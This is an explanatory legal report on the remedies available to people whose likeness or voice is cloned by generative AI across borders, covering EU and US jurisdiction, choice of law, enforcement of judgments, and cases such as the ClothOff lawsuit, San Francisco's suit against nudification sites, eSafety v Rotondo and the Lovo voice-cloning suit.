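# Legal remedies for people whose likeness is cloned by generative AI across borders

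## How a person cloned from abroad can seek a remedy

Generative AI systems can realistically imitate a real person's face, voice or body from a few photographs or a short recording. Such an imitation is a clone; statutes also call it a digital replica or a deepfake. An intimate deepfake shows a person nude or in a sexual act without consent. Clones appear in films and satire, and also in fake endorsements, telephone fraud and harassment. Many countries have some law that the person cloned could use, but courts and police mostly act within one country, and the people and companies behind a clone are often in several.

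Suppose a woman in Madrid finds a video of herself that she never recorded. An unknown person in another country (the maker) created it by copying photographs from her social media account into an app. A company in a third country (the tool operator) owns the app and runs the AI service behind it. The maker then posted the video on a US platform (the host), where her colleagues saw it. Louk (2026), in *Deepfakes, Real Enforcement Challenges*, treats this spread across borders as typical of intimate deepfakes, where the developer, servers, user and victim may each be in a different country.

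A person cloned from abroad can sue, ask the host to take the content down, complain to a regulator, or go to the police. A lawsuit is the main route to compensation, but it is slow and easy to lose. The person has to identify a defendant, find a court with jurisdiction (the power to decide the case), settle which country's law applies, prove a wrong under that law, and then enforce the judgment in a place where the defendant has money or servers. Failure at any step can leave them without compensation.

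### Personality rights, publicity rights and safe harbours

A personality right is a person's legal right, based on dignity or privacy, to control the use of their image, voice and name. The claimant does not have to be famous. China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, includes this right, and claimants there do not have to prove falsity, malice or commercial gain, as Peng and Lee explain in *Reimagining U.S. Tort Law for Deepfake Harms* (2025).

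The right of publicity is a right under US state law to control the commercial use of one's identity. It began as a privacy tort, or civil wrong, and has become closer to a property right. Most states recognise it, but some limit it to uses such as advertising and merchandise, which excludes deepfake pornography. Some courts also require proof that the claimant's identity already had market value, which an actress can provide but the woman in Madrid probably cannot if she is an accountant.

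A safe harbour frees a host from liability for what its users post, often on condition that the host removes unlawful material once it learns of it. The US copyright statute of 1998 and the EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 both contain conditional safe harbours. Section 230, a US statute, protects hosts much more broadly.

Countries disagree about what kind of right protects a person's likeness, which makes every later step in seeking a remedy harder. Dinwoodie (2026), in *Deepfakes and Private International Law*, contrasts this with copyright in the 1990s. When copying moved online, states already shared basic copyright norms, which they extended in two 1996 treaties. No comparable norms exist for a person's image. Two groups of scholars drafted model rules for cross-border intellectual property disputes. The American Law Institute included the right of publicity in its rules, but its European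 counterpart left it out.

### Finding the defendant

The woman in Madrid has only a username to start with. Makers usually use throwaway accounts and VPNs, which hide their location, and reposts soon make the original upload hard to find. Louk gives the example of sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift, which drew over 45 million views in the seventeen hours before they came down.

The platform hosting the clone may hold an email address and connection records for the account that posted it. A US statute (section 1782 of title 28) allows a federal court to order a company in its district to produce evidence for a foreign lawsuit, so the cloned person can ask the court for those records without suing the platform. If the maker used a VPN and a disposable email address, the records may not identify the maker.

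The tool operator can be just as hard to find. According to Louk, "nudification" websites, which turn ordinary photographs into nude images, often have false or outdated registration data, and many of their operators work from overseas. The host is therefore the only party in her case with a known name and address, though it neither made the video nor supplied the software.

### Finding a court

Suppose she finds the maker and he lives in Lyon. Spain and France both apply the Brussels I bis Regulation, the EU's law on jurisdiction and judgments in civil cases. Under its general rule, she would sue in the defendant's home courts, in France. In tort cases, Article 7(2) also lets her sue in the courts of "the place where the harmful event occurred or may occur".

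The Court of Justice of the European Union has long read those words to cover both the place where the defendant acted and the place where the damage arose. In *Shevill* (1995), a newspaper libel case, it held that a claimant could sue for the whole harm where the publisher was established, or sue in each country where the paper circulated for only the harm done there. Lawyers call the second option the mosaic rule.

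The internet forced a change because a web page is accessible everywhere at once. One of the two cases that brought the change closely resembles a cloning dispute. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment in Joined Cases C-509/09 and C-161/10* (2011), the website of the British *Sunday Mirror* ran an item headed "Kylie Minogue is back with Olivier Martinez". Martinez, a French actor, sued the publisher in France for intruding on his private life and infringing his right to his image. The publisher replied that the case wasn't closely enough connected to France. In its judgment, known as *eDate*, the Court allowed such claims and held that a victim of online harm to personality may sue in the country where she has her "centre of interests" for all the damage. That is generally the country where she habitually resides, but it can be another country if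 her work gives her especially close ties there.

In 2015 an Estonian company asked the Estonian courts to make a Swedish trade association remove it from an online blacklist. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Bolagsupplysningen and Ilsjan* (2017) extended the centre-of-interests rule to companies and settled who may order removal. A request to correct or delete online content is "single and indivisible", the Court reasoned, so only a court with jurisdiction over the entire damage can hear it. For the woman in Madrid and a maker in Lyon, the options are these:

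| Where she sues | Damage she can claim | Can the court order removal? |
|---|---|---|
| France, where the maker lives | All | Yes |
| Spain, her centre of interests | All | Yes |
| Any other EU country where users can see the video | Only the damage in that country | No |

The meaning of "all" is open to argument. Treppoz (2026), in *Deepfakes and Private International Law*, reads *eDate* as giving the home court worldwide jurisdiction, but the Court's press release refers only to all damage within the European Union. A claimant can sue at home on either reading. The narrower one would make little difference to an accountant whose life is in Madrid, but it could greatly reduce the damages available in her home court to an actress with a career in Los Angeles. Treppoz also sees the rule as a political choice to give claimants a home advantage that makes up for the dangers of the internet.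 The Court, however, held in 2017 that the rule exists for the sound administration of justice, not to protect claimants.

The mosaic rule may change. A European Commission report of June 2025 recorded complaints that the rule multiplies the available courts and that a court should not have jurisdiction merely because content is accessible in its country, according to EAPIL's *The European Commission Issues Its Report* (2025). The Asser Institute's *European Commission publishes long-awaited report on Brussels I bis Regulation* adds that the Commission will start a formal review, covering privacy torts and defendants from outside the EU. On 18 June 2026, the Court of Justice ruled in Case C-232/25 on jurisdiction over personality claims arising from audiovisual content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Court of Justice of the European Union issued ruling on jurisdiction* (2026).

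If the maker is domiciled in Manila instead, Article 7(2) does not apply, because it covers only defendants domiciled in the EU. Spain's own rules then decide whether a Madrid court can hear the case. Treppoz expects much the same result, since national systems widely accept the place of the wrong as a ground of jurisdiction. The same applies to an app owner or a platform outside the EU. However, several large US platforms serve European users through Irish subsidiaries, and a claim against an Irish company falls under the regulation.

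She could also sue in the United States. A US platform can hardly object to being sued in its home state, although Section 230 may defeat the claim. Suing a foreign maker is harder because the US Constitution's guarantee of due process limits a court's power over defendants from elsewhere. *US Congress Passes Historic Libel Tourism Bill* (2010), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives the working rule that a court has no jurisdiction based on online content unless the publisher aimed it specifically at the court's state. A video of a Madrid accountant, made for her colleagues to see, is not aimed at California. The app owner may sell subscriptions to Californians, but her claim would also have to arise from or relate to those sales, and it does not obviously do so if the video's maker bought his subscription in Manila.

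New York's highest court has taken a more generous view in copyright. In *Penguin v. American Buddha* (2011), it held that when someone uploads a printed literary work without permission, the injury occurs where the copyright holder is for the purposes of the state's jurisdiction statute. Treppoz compares this to *eDate*. The reasoning favours claimants based in New York, so it would not help a claimant in Spain even if courts applied it to clones.

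### Settling which law applies

A court with jurisdiction does not always apply its own country's law. For most torts, EU courts determine the applicable law under common rules in the Rome II Regulation, but Article 1(2)(g) excludes violations of privacy and personality rights, including defamation. Codazzi, Eichmüller and Pasqua (2026), in *EAPIL YRN 5th Research Project*, describe the result as a set of diverse national solutions and note that the Commission's 2025 report on Rome II again pointed to this fragmentation.

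The gap goes back to a political disagreement. Member states balance free expression and privacy differently, which Ellex's *Rome II Regulation*, a law firm's commentary, gives as a main reason the legislators could not agree on a common rule. Newspapers in countries with strong press protection did not want to answer to the stricter privacy laws of other countries, an understandable worry that AI clones do not remove, since satirists use them too. In 2012 the European Parliament's legal affairs committee proposed filling the gap while still letting states apply their constitutional rules on press freedom (Cuniberti, *Report of European Parliament on Future Choice of Law Rule*, 2012), but nothing came of it. Kenny and Gilligan (2026) find that the omission, once thought temporary, has persisted and that no reform is currently planned.

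National rules differ enough to change who wins. Under Article 24 of Italy's private international law statute, the law of a person's nationality determines whether she has a personality right and what it contains, while the law of the place of the wrong determines the consequences of infringement. Treppoz illustrates this with the influencer Khaby Lame, imagined as a Senegalese national living in Italy. An Italian court could hear his claim over a clone, but it would have to apply Senegalese law to decide whether he had any right to his own image.

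French courts reject that approach. In 1988 France's highest civil court decided a claim by Farah Diba, the widow of the last Shah of Iran, against a French newspaper that had printed photographs of her without permission. The newspaper argued that Iranian law did not recognise personality rights, but the court applied the law of the place where the wrong occurred. French courts have no clear precedent on where an online wrong occurs, but a 2022 draft code would apply the law of the victim's centre of interests. Treppoz points out that if France adopted it, a French actress cloned in the United States could sue in France, under French law alone, over a video visible everywhere.

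If the woman in Madrid sues in Italy because the clone's maker lives there, the applicable law depends on her nationality, not where she lives. The Italian court would apply Spanish law if she were Spanish and Moroccan law if she were Moroccan. A Madrid court would apply Spain's own conflict rules. Under *eDate*, a court may not in principle subject an online service provider established in another EU country to stricter requirements than its home law does. An app company in Tallinn could rely on this rule, but one in Manila could not.

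In the United States, the rules for choosing which country's law applies vary by state, and Dinwoodie calls choice of law in publicity cases "really a mess". Several courts have asked whether a foreign claimant had publicity rights in the place where he or she was domiciled. Dinwoodie warns against relying on this test, even though it would seem to favor people from countries with strong personality rights. Many of the decisions concerned the estates of dead people, where a court has good reason to want a single law for all the property. The American Law Institute's model rules would instead apply the law of each country where direct and substantial damage results. Both approaches lead to Spanish law for a video that did its harm in Madrid, but they give different results for a celebrity with fans in thirty countries.

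### Proving a wrong

Under a personality right, she can simply argue that her face was used without her consent. Under US law, she would have to fit the same facts into torts that courts developed for other purposes, which Peng and Lee review. Defamation requires a false statement that viewers would take as fact. False light, which some states do not recognise, requires a highly offensive portrayal by someone who knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Intentional infliction of emotional distress requires extreme and outrageous conduct, which judges have been slow to find in online cases. An anonymous maker's state of mind is hard to prove under any of these torts.

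If the maker labels the video "AI-generated", viewers may no longer take it as a statement of fact about her, which would weaken her defamation claim even though the video may be just as humiliating.

A person whose clone advertises a product may also be able to bring a false endorsement claim under the Lanham Act, the US federal trademark statute. In *Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023), however, the Supreme Court held that the Act does not reach purely foreign conduct, and by five votes to four it required relevant conduct inside the United States, not merely effects there. Dinwoodie finds that lower courts have since followed this closely. The Act therefore does not cover a clone made in Manila to advertise to Spaniards.

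English law takes a different approach. In *Fenty v. Arcadia* (2015), the Court of Appeal reached something like an image right through passing off, a tort against misrepresenting the source of goods. To use it, a claimant must have a trade to protect.

A strong right alone does not solve a European claimant's problem. Karabegovic (2026), in *Deepfakes, the Right of Publicity, and the Right to One's Own Image*, compares the American and European rights and concludes that neither can fully deal with the structural obstacles to protection against deepfakes. Under both, a court must also weigh freedom of expression.

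### Enforcing the judgment abroad

Suppose a Madrid court awards her €30,000 and orders the video's removal. She can enforce the judgment against the maker in Lyon, because Brussels I bis also covers the enforcement of judgments between EU countries. Outside the EU, enforcement depends on a treaty or on whether the other country's own law allows it.

The *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2019), usually called the Hague Judgments Convention, requires courts in participating states to recognise each other's civil judgments without reopening the merits. The Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), an intergovernmental organisation, produced the treaty. It has bound the EU since September 2023 and the United Kingdom since July 2025, according to the Dutch government's treaty database entry for the *Convention on the recognition and enforcement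 of foreign judgments*. The United States signed it in March 2022 but has not ratified it.

The Convention is almost useless to a cloned person. Article 2 excludes defamation, privacy and intellectual property, which cover most of the claims a lawyer would bring for her. She might argue that a right to one's image, grounded in dignity, is none of the three, but her judgment would still have to satisfy Article 5, which lists the links between the case and the original court that make a judgment eligible for enforcement. The link for torts covers only death, physical injury and damage to tangible property, and requires that the harmful act took place in the country of judgment. Humiliation does not qualify, and the maker acted in Manila. Unless he had lived or had a branch in Spain, or had submitted to the Spanish court, she would have no obvious basis for enforcement. Nor could she use the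 Convention to enforce an interim order to take the video down during the lawsuit, because it does not count interim measures as judgments.

Article 15 lets states recognise more judgments under their own law. US courts enforce foreign money judgments "quite liberally", according to Letters Blogatory's *The United States Signs the Judgments Convention* (2022), a post on a blog about cross-border litigation. The main exception is speech. Congress passed the *Securing the Protection of our Enduring and Established Constitutional Heritage Act* (2010), or SPEECH Act, to stop claimants from suing American authors in countries with claimant-friendly libel laws and then collecting in the United States.

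The Act applies to foreign judgments for "defamation", which it defines broadly. The definition takes in any similar claim that speech is false, has caused emotional distress, or has "presented any person in a false light". A US court may enforce such a judgment only if the claimant proves two things, plus a third if the defendant is an online service:

- The foreign law gave speech at least as much protection as the First Amendment and the law of the US state concerned, or a court there would have found the defendant liable anyway.
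- The foreign court's jurisdiction over the defendant met US due process standards.
- A judgment against an online service is consistent with Section 230.

If she loses on any of these grounds, she will normally have to pay the other side's reasonable legal fees. A US defendant can also ask a federal court to declare the judgment unenforceable before she tries to enforce it, but the defendant then bears the burden of proof.

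Under European law, a Madrid court may hear her whole claim because she lives in Madrid. The US jurisdiction test removes much of that advantage because it depends on the defendant's own conduct towards Spain, not on where she lives. She would have a stronger case if she could show that the maker aimed the video at Spain, for example by captioning it in Spanish and tagging her employer.

The parties would seriously contest whether her judgment counts as one for "defamation". If the Spanish court found that a company had used her face in an advertisement without permission, and did not consider truth or reputation, she could argue that the Act does not apply, since it covers only foreign defamation judgments. That argument looks weak for an intimate deepfake, because distress and dishonour are the substance of the complaint. Her lawyers in Madrid would therefore need to draft the claim with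 a later American judge in mind.

Removal orders raise the same difficulty. EU law does not prevent a national court from ordering worldwide removal, but Treppoz concedes that such an order "might be quite weak" where it needs American recognition.

### Routes outside the civil courts

Most people cloned from abroad would write to the platform first, and rightly, because they can do so without identifying a defendant, hiring a foreign lawyer or winning a judgment. Haynes Boone's *As Deepfakes Proliferate, Legal Protections Struggle to Keep Pace* explains that in the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove intimate deepfakes within 48 hours of notice. However, a request to one platform doesn't bring compensation or remove copies on other sites.

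Complaining to a regulator shifts the cost of the case and the work of investigating it to a public body, but any fines go to the state, not to the person cloned. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, can bind a company with no European office if it offers services to people in the EU. However, Dinwoodie thinks US courts are unlikely to enforce foreign public regulation directly.

The police have powers that a victim lacks, such as searching a suspect's devices, so a criminal complaint is attractive when the maker is unknown. It can fail even in a purely domestic case. Louk describes a 2023 incident in New Jersey in which a classmate used a nudification site on a teenager's Instagram photographs and shared the results on Snapchat. The teenager knew who had done it, but prosecutors brought no charges because they could not use the information that school officials had gathered, and the suspect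 and the witnesses refused to cooperate or hand over their devices.

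## The ClothOff lawsuit and the Rotondo penalty, two attempts to reach makers and operators abroad

The New Jersey teenager whose classmate escaped charges appears to be the plaintiff in a rarer kind of case, a victim's lawsuit against the tool's operator. The plaintiff was 14 when a classmate used an app called ClothOff to make fake nude images of her, according to Fox News' *Teen girl sues AI company ClothOff over fake nude images*. She sued the classmate first, then sued the company behind the app in New Jersey's federal court in October 2025, when she was 17. Shane Vogt, a Florida trial lawyer, and a Yale Law School clinic represent her.

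The first lawsuit produced little information, even though the defendant was known and in the same state. Vogt told Indicator, a publication about digital deception, that at first his client only wanted to find out what had happened and which images the classmate had used. But some of her claims relied on federal child pornography statutes, so people invoked their Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate themselves. After that, Vogt said, it was extremely difficult to get information out of anybody.

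### The case against ClothOff

The new suit names AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd., a company registered in the British Virgin Islands. It also names Alaiksandr Babichau and Dasha Babicheva, siblings from Minsk, Belarus, whom her lawyers accuse of developing and running ClothOff. *The Guardian* had earlier linked the two to the app. India Weekly reported that Telegram is a nominal defendant because it hosted bots that gave access to ClothOff. A plaintiff usually joins a nominal defendant so that the court's order will bind it, without accusing it of the main wrong.

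The plaintiff's central complaint is that the defendants offered to undress nearly anyone without safeguards against child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, according to Mealey's *Minor Sues Over ClothOff AI That Turns Images Into 'Hyperrealistic' Porn* (2025). Vogt believes that existing law, including product liability, is enough to win. Product liability concerns defects in what a company sells, so the court would examine the operator's own design, and the plaintiff would not have to prove what the classmate intended. Section 230 would also be a weaker defence for ClothOff than for a host, because ClothOff itself generated the image.

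ClothOff told Fox News that using its service to create child sexual abuse material is "technically impossible" and that it blocks attempts to depict minors or people who have not consented. The claim about consent is hard to believe, because software cannot tell from a photograph whether the person in it agreed. According to New Jersey 101.5, the plaintiff's lawyers allege that ClothOff users made abuse images of 21 girls in Spain, aged 11 to 17, in September 2023.

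She wants a court to make the owners delete all the images and stop operating. The two major app stores have removed ClothOff and most social platforms have banned it, but people can still use it on the web and through a Telegram bot, according to TechCrunch's *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight deepfake*. Her lawyers allege that several other nudification services use ClothOff's API, which lets other programs send it images. If so, closing ClothOff would also disrupt those services.

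In the same month, Italy's data protection authority ordered the British Virgin Islands company to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority did not have to wait for a trial, but it has little direct power over a company with no known office or money in Italy.

### Serving defendants in Minsk and the British Virgin Islands

Before a court can decide a case, the plaintiff normally has to deliver the court papers to the defendant in a legally valid way, which is called service. TechCrunch found that even locating ClothOff's defendants had been difficult. No report of completed service, a default or a ruling seems to have appeared by early December 2026, more than a year after the plaintiff filed.

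US courts can be flexible about the method. Rule 4(f)(3) of the federal civil procedure rules lets a judge approve service abroad by email or through a website. The New Jersey federal court applies a three-part test, which Kalish and Madara, in *Federal Court Approves Email and Website Service on Foreign Defendant*, set out:

- No treaty prohibits the method.
- The method is reasonably likely to give the defendant notice.
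- The plaintiff has made a good-faith effort to serve the papers in the usual way.

Kalish and Madara describe a patent case in which the court first refused such a request because the plaintiff had supplied too few facts. The court agreed once the plaintiff showed that it could not confirm the defendant's true address in China despite reasonable diligence. In similarly strict guidance on cases against online sellers, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey says plaintiffs should explain how they looked for and checked each defendant's address. The guidance cites a 2021 decision in which a judge rejected a bare assertion that the treaty route would be too slow, costly and possibly fruitless.

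The plaintiff's lawyers might be able to notify the defendants through ClothOff's website or Telegram bot. A judge would probably first require them to document their attempts to serve the defendants in Belarus and the British Virgin Islands.

### What a default judgment is worth

If defendants receive the papers and do not respond, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, which decides the case without a trial. The court generally accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, except those about the amount of damages. It must still find that it has jurisdiction and that the alleged facts amount to a legal wrong.

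A plaintiff can therefore lose even when the defendant never answers the complaint. Winston & Strawn, a law firm, describes a Florida patent case in which the judge allowed the plaintiff to serve a Hong Kong company by email. The company contacted the court informally but never filed an answer. The plaintiff had accused a whole line of products without identifying a specific model, and the judge dismissed the case after three years.

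A plaintiff who wins by default still has to find assets to collect. If ClothOff's owners keep their money in accounts that nobody can trace, a million-dollar award against them may yield nothing. If the money is in Minsk, the plaintiff needs a Belarusian court to recognise the judgment.

A default judgment is more useful for closing a site. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford University, told Fortune (2024) that if the site owners ignored a similar lawsuit in San Francisco, the city could seek orders affecting domain-name registrars, web hosts and payment processors. Such orders could effectively shut the sites.

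Copyright owners already use this method. In November 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan ordered WeLib, a "shadow library" of pirated books, to pay 13 publishers $19.5 million after it defaulted, and directed hosting companies and internet providers to disable its domains, according to Law360's *Book Publishers Win $19.5M Default Judgment Against WeLib*. The domains can be disabled without finding WeLib's owners or their bank accounts. A similar order against ClothOff could make the app harder to reach, but its owners could register a new domain, and the order would not remove images that users had already saved and shared.

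### San Francisco's suit against nudification sites

In August 2024, more than a year before the teenager sued, San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 of the most-visited nudification websites. He brought the case for the People of the State of California under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows public lawyers to treat breaches of other laws as unlawful business practices. He alleged breaches of laws on deepfake pornography, image-based abuse and child pornography. He asked for the sites' removal, a permanent ban on running similar ones, and civil penalties, but not compensation for the women and girls in the images.

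Chiu's office had not identified many of the owners when it filed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024). The office sued 50 defendants, most under placeholder names. The Express Tribune's *AI undressing websites face legal action as San Francisco files lawsuit* reports that the named defendants included companies in Florida, New Mexico and the United Kingdom and a man in Estonia. The amended complaint, the San Francisco City Attorney's *People of the State of California v. Sol Ecom, Inc*, lists Louk among the city's lawyers, so his pessimism about tracing site owners comes from experience.

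By February 2026 the suit covered the operators of 22 services, and the city had served eight defendants. Chiu gave an update on six defendants in an interview for Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*:

| Defendant | Position in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Briver LLC | Settled |
| Richard Tang | Settled |
| Itai Tech | Default judgment expected |
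| Defirex | Default judgment expected |
| CodeBionic Labs | Default judgment expected |
| Gaofan Xu | Not yet served |

Briver, the New Mexico company, agreed to pay $100,000 in civil penalties and accepted a permanent ban on running such sites, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). The three companies facing default are all European. Itai Tech is British, and the other two have the Estonian company form. A default judgment may close their sites in California, but San Francisco would have to seek enforcement in Britain or Estonia to collect a penalty from assets there, and courts often refuse to enforce another country's public penalties.

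The city has had more success in closing sites than in collecting money. Ten were offline or blocked in California by June 2025, and eleven by February 2026. Some domain registrars and registries helped voluntarily, before any contested judgment. Some of the sites counted may only have blocked Californians, which would not help the woman in Madrid because the maker in Manila could still open them. The operators can also start again under another name, and the city's amended complaint of March 2025 had already added more websites run by the defendants.

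In July 2026 San Francisco ordered Apple and Google to remove nudify apps from their app stores. Unlike the apps' operators, the two companies are easy to find and have a lot to lose in California. Ars Technica's *San Francisco orders Apple, Google to remove nudify apps from app stores* (2026) reported an official's estimate that they had probably made millions in fees from such apps.

Meta avoided the problem of a foreign defendant by suing in the defendant's home courts. In June 2025 it brought a case in Hong Kong against Joy Timeline HK Limited, the company behind the CrushAI nudification apps, to stop it advertising them on Meta's platforms. A judgment there would bind the company without needing recognition abroad. Few victims could afford to sue in a foreign court, and Meta was enforcing its advertising rules, so even a complete win would not compensate anyone whose photograph the apps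 had altered.

Even with free lawyers, most victims could not bring a case like the New Jersey teenager's, because they would not know which operator to sue. Chiu told Mantzarlis that it is almost impossible to determine which website generated a particular image. The teenager, however, says she knows which app her classmate used.

### Unmasking an anonymous maker

San Francisco's investigation also shows how long it can take to identify hidden operators. Even with a team of public lawyers, the city did not name the previously unknown owners of some of the largest sites until March 2025, seven months after filing. Eleven months later, it had still not served one of the defendants.

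A private person can try to identify the maker of a clone through the platform that hosts it. In the United States, she can sue a "Doe", a defendant whose name she does not yet know, and ask the judge for permission to subpoena the platform. If she plans to sue in another country, she can apply under section 1782 instead. She has to show three things:

- The platform resides or can be found in the federal court's district.
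- She will use the records in a proceeding before a foreign court.
- She has an interest in that proceeding.

In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that the foreign lawsuit need only be within reasonable contemplation. The woman in Madrid could therefore ask a California court for the account's records before she had identified anyone to sue in Spain.

The judge can still refuse the request. Under *Intel*, judges consider whether the foreign court would welcome the evidence, whether the applicant is trying to get around that country's limits on gathering it, and how burdensome the request is. The account holder or the platform may also argue that the First Amendment protects anonymous speech. That argument is stronger for a satirist than for someone who posted an intimate deepfake.

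The platform's records may lead only to an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, and she would have to ask the internet provider who was using it. If the provider is in Manila, an American court probably cannot help, and she would need a Philippine court or the police. Payment records may be more useful, because a maker who subscribed to the app may have used a card in his own name. The app's payment company would hold those records, so she would first have to find out which app he used.

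### Rotondo and the limits of a removal notice

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, already had the name and email address of the man it was pursuing, Anthony Rotondo, who lived in the Philippines. Between November 2022 and May 2023, he posted twelve intimate deepfakes of six Australian public figures on a site called MrDeepFakes.com. He would find a photograph online, upload it to a webpage that generated a nude version, and save the result, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 4)* (2025).

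Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 covered Rotondo although he lived abroad. Section 75 bans posting an intimate image without consent if either the poster or the person shown ordinarily lives in Australia. The image only has to appear to show the person. One of the women wrote in her complaint that the video was clearly fake and that she still felt "violated, vulnerable and completely without agency". Rotondo argued that the court could not penalise him until the women had won a defamation case, which would have been difficult with an obvious fake, but the judge rejected this.

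On 5 May 2023 the regulator emailed Rotondo a notice to remove images of two of the women within 24 hours and a direction to delete his copies and post no more of them. He replied that evening that he did not live in Australia and that the notice "means nothing to me", adding, "Get an arrest warrant if you think you are right." He then posted six more deepfakes, some in retaliation against people involved in issuing the notice. The regulator sent him two fines of A$3,300 each, which he ignored.

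Five months later he flew to Australia on holiday, partly to watch a car race on the Gold Coast. The Australian Federal Police told the regulator that he had landed in Brisbane on 10 October. The case then moved quickly:

- **19 October:** The regulator sued him.
- **20 October:** A judge ordered him to remove the images, post no others and keep the court papers confidential.
- **25 October:** The regulator served the order by sending it to several email addresses associated with him.
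- **26 October:** He replied with copies to 49 other addresses, some of them apparently belonging to media outlets. He attached the confidential papers, including the list of the women's names, and another deepfake.
- **27 October:** A judge issued a warrant for his arrest for contempt of court, and Queensland police arrested him on unrelated charges.

Rotondo's reply removed any doubt that he had received the order. His earlier email also helped the regulator get the warrant. In the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 2)* (2023), the judge inferred from the email that Rotondo knew how hard it would be to act against him in the Philippines. The judge concluded that he would probably return there to avoid the consequences unless police detained him.

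About a week after his arrest, Rotondo gave the regulator his login details, and its staff took the images down. The first two images had been online for almost a year. In December 2023 the Federal Court of Australia fined him A$25,000 for contempt. The judge gave him credit for cooperating but doubted, in *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 3)* (2023), that Rotondo would have been so accommodating if he had been free and perhaps in another country.

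That doubt is hard to dismiss, because the regulator had a clear statute, a named man and a working email address, and still achieved nothing for five months. He became reachable because he chose to travel to Australia, where the police noticed his arrival and separate criminal charges then kept him in custody. The court later accepted that the images would probably have stayed online without his cooperation. If the maker in Manila never visits Spain, a Spanish authority with the same powers might get only a dismissive email.

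In September 2025 the court ordered Rotondo to pay A$343,500 and the regulator's legal costs. He owed A$15,000 for each of the first five posts, A$18,500 for the sixth, and A$35,000 for each of the six that followed the removal notice. The court added A$20,000 for ignoring the notice and A$20,000 for ignoring the direction. The regulator had asked for between A$400,000 and A$450,000. The theoretical maximum for ignoring the notice exceeded A$26 million, as did the maximum for ignoring the direction, because each day counted as a separate breach.

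In *Court orders $343,500 penalty for posting deepfakes of Australian women*, the regulator eSafety presented the result as a strong message to others. The penalty may deter people who live in Australia or want to visit. MrDeepFakes.com has shut down since the case began.

There appears to be no public record of whether Rotondo has paid. He told the court that he had no money and could not pay any penalty. He gave no evidence of this, but the judge accepted that he was not well-resourced. Any money he pays will go to the Australian government, so the six women would have to bring their own claims to get compensation.

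## Voice actors against cloning companies in New York, Beijing and Berlin

Voice actors in New York, Beijing and Berlin have sued for compensation over clones of their voices. They are better placed than most cloned people, because they sell their voices for a living and can show a court what a recording costs. They also sued defendants within the courts' jurisdiction, so their cases test whether the law recognises voice cloning as a wrong. The New York and Beijing defendants were companies that made or sold the clones, and the Berlin defendant was a YouTuber who had used a voice tool.

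### Lovo and the Fiverr recordings

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice-over actors in New York who both took small jobs through Fiverr, an online freelance marketplace. In 2019 a user called "tomlsg" paid Sage $400 to record what he said were test scripts for radio ads, to be used only internally. In 2020 an anonymous user paid Lehrman $1,200 and promised in writing to use his recordings only for a research project. According to their complaint, both buyers worked for Lovo, a company that sells text-to-speech software, and "tomlsg" was one of its founders.

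In July 2023 the two actors heard a podcast whose artificial narrator sounded exactly like Lehrman. The narrator was a Lovo voice called "Kyle Snow". Sage then found that Lovo was offering a clone of her voice as "Sally Coleman". When their lawyer wrote to Lovo, the company confirmed that it had made both voices from the Fiverr recordings but insisted that it had permission and that sales were negligible. The actors sued in May 2024.

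Lovo asked the court to dismiss every claim. In July 2025, the judge dismissed most of the federal claims and let the main state-law claims go ahead (Oetken, 2025, *Opinion and Order*). A judge has to assume at that stage that the complaint is true, so the ruling settles which legal theories fit a cloned voice, not whether Lovo did what the actors allege.

The trademark claim failed even though Oetken accepted that a voice can work like a trademark and that the speaker need not be a celebrity. Trademark law protects signs that identify where a product comes from, and these actors' voices were the product itself. He compared the claim to a 1990 case in which Babe Ruth's daughters could not stop a baseball calendar that included photographs of him, because the photographs showed what was in the calendar, not who had made it. He also worried that an actor who owned the sound of her voice as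 a trademark could sue a new actor who happened to sound like her, since the Lanham Act does not require intent.

Copyright law gave the actors little more help, because it protects a recording but not the voice in it. The US Copyright Act expressly allows a new recording that imitates the sounds of an old one, and a clone reading new words is such a recording. Sage could proceed with her claim over a clip of her real recording that Lovo had played to investors. Oetken dismissed the actors' claim that Lovo had infringed their copyright by training its software on the recordings, because they had not explained in their complaint what training involves, but he let them try again.

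The actors' best claim was under Sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law, which forbid the use of a living person's name, likeness or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Lovo argued that because New York had added a separate section on digital replicas of dead people, the legislature must have meant to leave out replicas of the living. Oetken disagreed. He reasoned that the legislature had no need to mention living people, because the state's highest court had already held, in Lindsay Lohan's 2018 case over a video game character, that a computer-generated image can count as a portrait. He also held that Lovo could not escape liability by giving the clones invented names.

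The time limit was a more serious problem. A claim under Section 51 normally expires one year after first publication, and Lovo had used Sage's voice publicly since 2020. Oetken thought it plausible that software which keeps producing new clips republishes the voice and restarts the one-year period. That reasoning would help anyone who discovers a clone late, but he left the question open for trial.

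The contract claims also survived, since the Fiverr chat messages could amount to a binding written agreement. A claim under New York's consumer protection law survived too. Lovo had promised subscribers full commercial rights to the voices, but state law required the actors' consent, and subscribers could be liable for using the clones. The actors could sue over that promise because they were competitors who had lost customers to Lovo.

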